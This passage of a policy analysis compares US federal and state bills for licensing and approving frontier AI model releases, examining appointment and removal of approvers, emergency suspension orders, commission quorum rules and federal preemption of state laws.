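| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December 2026 | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Advanced models need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican | The US institute and the commerce secretary | Models must meet federal standards, and the secretary can block a release |
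| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 | A program in the Energy Department | Developers must submit models for testing before release |
| Sanders bill | Unveiled on 23 September 2026 | A new cabinet department for AI | A permanent ban on superintelligence |
| Digital Platform Commission Act | Introduced in 2022 and 2023, never passed | A five-member commission | Rules for large online platforms, with no approval of AI safety protocols |

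The MONITOR Act comes closest to a full approval regime. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues say its licensing system would formalize what the Trump administration already does. Turning informal pressure into law would help developers in one respect, because they could ask a court whether the government had followed the statute.

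The SAFE AI Act is stricter. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them in-house. The US institute could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. Most of these measures would not start for 18 months, but the commerce secretary could halt a model almost immediately. For over a year, the secretary could therefore stop models before the government had written standards for judging them. Officials were in roughly the same position when they acted against Fable 5.

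MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act would leave the testing to IVOs. Government evaluators don't need a developer's business, but they work for a secretary who may want a particular result. IVOs would depend instead on developers for business, at least if developers choose them, as the July FRONTIER text allows. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, because there are only about five frontier developers. It also warns that requiring developers to pass a test before release is effective only if the US institute has the staff and tools to keep up.

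Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give the approver's role to the Energy Department. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make testing compulsory for developers above a set amount of computing power. The bill doesn't set a standard that a model must meet to pass. The department's weapons laboratories have long experience of secret technical work, which is an advantage. But the department also runs the Genesis Mission, a Trump program to speed up science with AI, so one secretary would be responsible for both promoting the technology and testing it. Congress separated those two jobs for nuclear power in 1974.

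Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and create a department for AI, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A cabinet department would have more influence in government than an office inside Commerce, but the president could dismiss its head just as easily.

The Digital Platform Commission Act comes closest to creating a true commission. Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, first introduced it in 2022, and the 2023 version covers AI more clearly. Its five commissioners would serve five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. A council of outside experts would propose technical standards and codes of conduct, and the commissioners would decide whether to adopt them. Bennet designed the commission to regulate online platforms, so Congress would have to give it the power to approve safety protocols.

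Other senators have not yet settled on a design. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for AI law, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a federal role in testing as the framework's main theme. Her party is about to take control of the committee, which gives her views more weight.

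### What the texts provide

Four of the proposals are specific enough to compare clause by clause.

| Question | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Digital Platform Commission Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head? | The commerce secretary | The commerce secretary | The energy secretary runs the program | The president, with the Senate's consent |
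| How long is the term? | None in the official summary | No fixed term | No fixed term | Five years |
| Who can dismiss the head? | The commerce secretary | The commerce secretary | The president, who can dismiss the energy secretary | The president, at will since *Slaughter* |
| Where does the money come from? | $100 million a year authorized for 2027 to 2029, plus fees | Fees that cover only the cost of registering developers | The department's budget | A budget voted by Congress |
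| Who has the last word? | The institute on licensing auditors; courts on penalties | The commerce secretary on emergency orders | The energy secretary | A majority of commissioners |
| What can courts review? | Final decisions, under the general law on agencies | Final emergency orders, but not provisional ones | Final decisions, under the general law on agencies | Final decisions, under the general law on agencies |
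| Must the approver publish reasons? | No specific duty in the official summary | Yes for final emergency orders, no for provisional orders or decisions not to act | Reports to Congress | Reasons for its rules |

The Great American AI Act would give the US institute a statutory basis for the first time. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the institute would license IVOs and could pay technical experts more than ordinary civil servants. The act would authorize $100 million a year, ten times what the institute receives now, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also includes a voluntary federal testing program. A commerce secretary could no longer abolish the institute or change its legal tasks by announcement,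 but could still replace its director quickly.

### The FRONTIER Act's one-line office

Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was one of them. Hashim and colleagues report that the two were still talking in December, but that Obernolte had not formally joined Trahan's revised version.

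The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would assign most of the work to an "Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security", an office it creates in one line of its definitions. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without Senate confirmation, which under secretaries of commerce normally need. The text gives the office no budget and no special power to hire experts. Yet within 180 days the under secretary would have to write minimum requirements for safety protocols, rules for licensing IVOs, and criteria for deciding which changes to a model or protocol are significant. The office would probably borrow staff from other parts of the department or rely heavily on industry drafts.

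The largest developers would have to hire an IVO to judge whether their protocols were adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. This is much more definite than a ban on "unreasonable" risk, though two honest assessors could still put very different numbers on the same danger. An IVO could recommend changes, and the developer would have to explain in writing how it planned to respond. The act itself doesn't penalize a developer for rejecting the advice, although the under secretary might write rules that require changes in some circumstances.

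Several of the under secretary's other powers would help a politician who wanted lenient treatment for the industry. The under secretary could raise but not lower the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the act. An IVO would lose its license if the under secretary found that technological change had made its methods obsolete. A commerce secretary who disliked an IVO's harsh reports could press for such a finding without having to dispute the reports.

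Congress could try to protect this under secretary from dismissal on the ground that the under secretary is an inferior officer. But in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court held that a Senate-confirmed superior must be able to review the decisions of patent judges appointed by the commerce secretary. An AI official whose decisions no superior could review would therefore need Senate confirmation, and *Slaughter* would almost certainly let the president dismiss that official at will. Any official whom Congress can still protect would need a superior with the power to reverse the official's decisions.

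### Emergency orders and the June shutdown

The July text gives its strongest power to the commerce secretary personally. The secretary could suspend a model, even one that a developer uses only in-house, after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary must consult the under secretary but doesn't need that official's agreement.

The procedure has two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The secretary can issue it without warning if the danger is too urgent to wait. A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only on a new finding. Each order must describe the danger, set out the conditions for lifting it, and name any fix that would remove the risk. Congress receives a copy within three days.

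These rules would have corrected several faults in the government's action against Anthropic in June. Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which an emergency order would have had to include. But under the bill, courts may not review a provisional order until a final order replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. The developer can ask for a hearing, but the secretary runs it and has 30 days to decide. Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days, so a provisional order could have kept them offline for just as long and ended without any judge reviewing it.

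The bill would also bar any federal official, "including the President", from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through an emergency order. A developer could sue to stop an action taken any other way. This is the bill's most direct limit on a president, but it applies only if catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for the restriction. An official who sent another export letter could cite concern about foreign access to sensitive technology, and the developer would have to persuade a court that this was a pretext.

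All these safeguards protect developers from excessive strictness. If an IVO believes a model poses an imminent catastrophe, it must tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary has no deadline for answering and no duty to explain a decision not to act. The regular reports to Congress would cover orders issued, renewed or lifted. A favor to a developer could therefore leave almost no official record, and under the commitment argument, such favors appear to be the bigger danger. It would help to add a clause requiring the secretary to answer each warning in writing within a week, with a copy to Congress.

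### Protections that Congress can still use

Senate confirmation lets senators question a nominee in public and reject one whose only qualification is loyalty, but it does little after that. If an agency's sole administrator leaves, a 1998 law usually lets the president choose an acting head from several groups of officials, who can serve for 210 days, or longer while a nomination is pending. An acting head could rule on two or three generations of models before the Senate voted on anyone. The law doesn't allow acting members on independent commissions, so a president who dismisses a commissioner has to leave the seat empty until the Senate confirms a replacement. This makes confirmation a much stronger check on a commission than on an agency with one head.

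Fees protect an approver only if someone is willing to collect and spend them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve so that its budget doesn't depend on an annual vote in Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 its new acting director, Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter, although the funding was still available. An AI statute could fix the fee in advance and require the approver to spend it on testing, so that a hostile director would at least have to break the law openly to withhold the money.

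A duty to publish reasons works best if nobody has to sue to enforce it. Congress could give an approval legal effect only after the approver has published the specialists' review and, if it overruled them, its reasons. The developer would then have a strong incentive to get these documents published, because it couldn't sell the model without them. Some details would have to go into a secret annex for security reasons, and an official could hide too much there. Letting a congressional committee read the annex would limit this abuse.

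Deadlines stop an approver from indefinitely delaying an application it has been told to refuse, but they can also rush the review. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that medicines the FDA approved just before its review deadlines were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later, although the FDA disputed this. A safer deadline would require the approver to publish either a decision or a list of the missing evidence, and would not count a missed deadline as approval.

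### A commission without a quorum

If Congress creates a five-member commission with a quorum of three and the president dismisses three members, the remaining two can't vote on anything. The effect on developers then depends on how the statute treats a protocol the commission hasn't ruled on.

| Rule on quorums | Release needs approval | Release goes ahead unless refused within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
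| Three members needed, two left | No new model can be released | Every new model can be released |
| A majority of the members in office is enough, two left | The two members decide | The two members decide |

If release needs approval, the president can block all new releases by dismissing commissioners, without ordering anyone to refuse a model. A company whose model the commission had approved before the dismissals could keep selling it while its rivals waited. The president would also control the length of the wait, because the Senate can't confirm people he hasn't nominated. He could hint that he would nominate new commissioners once the waiting companies had made promises like Anthropic's in June.

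If a model can go ahead unless the commission refuses, the president can let every model through by leaving the commission's seats empty. He wouldn't have to overrule a scientist or sign an approval, so after a disaster he could say that he had never approved the model. The commission's staff would have no power to stop a model, even if they thought it could help someone build a biological weapon.

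Both defaults exist at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, a five-member body with a quorum of three. In February 2017 it fell to two members after Trump chose a new acting chair and the previous chair resigned. Companies need the commission's approval to build interstate gas pipelines, so new projects waited about six months. Changes to electricity prices normally take effect after 60 days unless the commission acts. In its last days with a quorum, the commission approved several large pipelines and gave its staff temporary power to suspend price changes or make them subject to refund, so that they would not all take effect unchecked.

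The permissive rule had already caused trouble there in 2014, when the commissioners split two to two over the results of an electricity auction in New England and much higher prices took effect automatically. A federal appeals court later said it could not review the result because the commission had issued no decision. Under a 2018 change in the law, an increase that takes effect through a tie or a missing quorum counts as an approval that people can challenge, and each commissioner must explain his or her position in writing. Any AI statute that lets models go ahead by default should copy both rules.

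Lowering the quorum lets a commission keep working with vacant seats, but it also lets a president take control by firing the members who oppose him. The FTC counts a majority of the members in office as a quorum, so it could keep operating without its two Democrats.

A supermajority rule is harder to get around, provided it requires a fixed number of votes. Suppose releasing a dangerous model takes four votes on a five-member body, and no party may hold more than three seats. A president who wants the model released needs at least one vote from outside his party. If he dismisses the two opposing members, only three are left, so he must get the Senate to confirm at least one more before there can be four votes. A rule requiring four-fifths of the members *voting* would not stop him, because three votes out of three would satisfy it.

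Against a president who is too lenient, the most useful combination left to Congress is required approval, a fixed number of votes, and seats that can be filled only with Senate confirmation. But a president whose party controls the Senate can fill the seats fairly quickly, and could meet the party limit by choosing sympathetic independents. A court might also object to the party limit, since *Slaughter* did not settle whether Congress may restrict appointments in this way. And the combination does not stop a president from blocking models, since dismissing two members would be enough.

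The Federal Election Commission has the opposite default. It has six members, at most three from one party, and needs four votes to act. When the members split three to three, it takes no enforcement action, which benefits the suspected violator. An AI commission that needed four votes to *refuse* a model would be biased toward release in the same way.

Congress could deal with the risk of a freeze by setting different defaults for different models. Models that independent tests place well below every danger threshold could go ahead after 30 days of silence, while the most dangerous ones would always need a vote. A president who emptied the commission could then hold up only a few models. But the official who decided which models counted as dangerous would become the new target for pressure. A senior career scientist might do that job during a vacancy, although courts have disagreed about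 how far staff can use a board's powers while it has no quorum.

### State approvers

A president can't dismiss a state official, but a governor could easily control some of the state bodies considered in California and New York.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members with the state senate's consent, including experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, and legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. Members could not take instructions from anyone or hold a financial interest in a company the board regulated. But they would have served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, so a governor could have replaced a majority of the board. The board would mainly have approved the state's regulations and guidance, including the rules on which models the act covered,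 and would not have approved individual safety protocols.

New York's office under the RAISE Act answers to the superintendent of the Department of Financial Services, whom the governor appoints with the state senate's consent and can dismiss at will. The department normally covers its costs by charging the companies it regulates, which makes it less dependent on the yearly budget than most executive agencies. It has also spent years supervising large banks and insurers, so it is used to dealing with companies that can outspend it. Neither its funding nor its experience would protect the superintendent from a governor who wanted a developer to open offices in New York.

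California's Public Utilities Commission has much stronger protection. The state constitution gives its five members staggered six-year terms and lets only the legislature remove them, by a two-thirds vote of each house, for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption. *Slaughter* doesn't affect these protections.

The governor still chooses the commission's president, who has considerable influence over its agenda. At the end of 2002, Governor Gray Davis replaced Loretta Lynch as president with Michael Peevey, a former head of a large electricity company. Lynch remained an ordinary commissioner until her term ended. Emails that came to light in 2014 showed that, despite commissioners' secure terms, Peevey's office had dealt privately with another utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, including over which judge would hear one of the company's cases.

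The same commission has already decided whether to release an AI product. In August 2023 it voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise run paid driverless taxis in San Francisco at all hours, despite objections from city officials. One of the three votes came from John Reynolds, who had been a lawyer at Cruise. In October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles, an ordinary executive agency under the governor, suspended the company's driverless permits. The protected commission was more permissive here than the unprotected agency, but the two had different jobs, and one case can't show which form is safer.

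Governors can also put pressure on boards they don't control. California's privacy agency has a five-member board, and the governor appoints only two members. In April 2025, while the board was writing rules on automated decisions, Governor Newsom wrote to warn it against going too far. Technology companies had made similar complaints. The following week the board agreed to narrow the draft considerably. Newsom's letter was public and some of his objections were reasonable, so this may have been ordinary persuasion, but he also signs or vetoes the agency's budget.

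California could give an AI approver the secure terms its utilities commissioners have, along with SB 1047's bans on outside instructions and financial interests. The legislature could also let the members elect their own chair. The AI plans Newsom announced in 2026 rest partly on executive orders, which his successor could cancel without a vote after he leaves office in January 2027.

### Federal attempts to override the states

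The federal government can't fire a state approver, but it can try to remove the approver's powers. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directing officials to look for federal grants they could withhold from states with laws he considered burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so a state can resist if it is willing to lose some federal funding and fight in court.

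An act of Congress would be far more effective. The Great American AI Act would override, for three years, state laws aimed specifically at AI model development. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but argues that the bill as written would do more harm than good because of the override.

The July FRONTIER text is narrower in subject but has no expiry date. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers in disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. The audit clause also covers any state requirement related to catastrophic risk that a developer obtain "approval" to release a model. The bill would therefore prevent states from creating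 approvers, and it would not create a federal one to do the same work.

The three December proposals leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Representative Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. If Congress passed it in that form, California could block a model that the commerce secretary had accepted, so developers would have to satisfy two approvers who answer to different politicians.

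That would slow them down, and large companies could fairly complain if fifty states each demanded their own tests. A compromise would let states adopt stricter standards but require them to accept one another's test results. A president could also tell state approvers that a model was safe for reasons they weren't cleared to see. The override clause may return anyway, because Trump has wanted to limit state AI laws since 2025 and could veto a bill that left it out.
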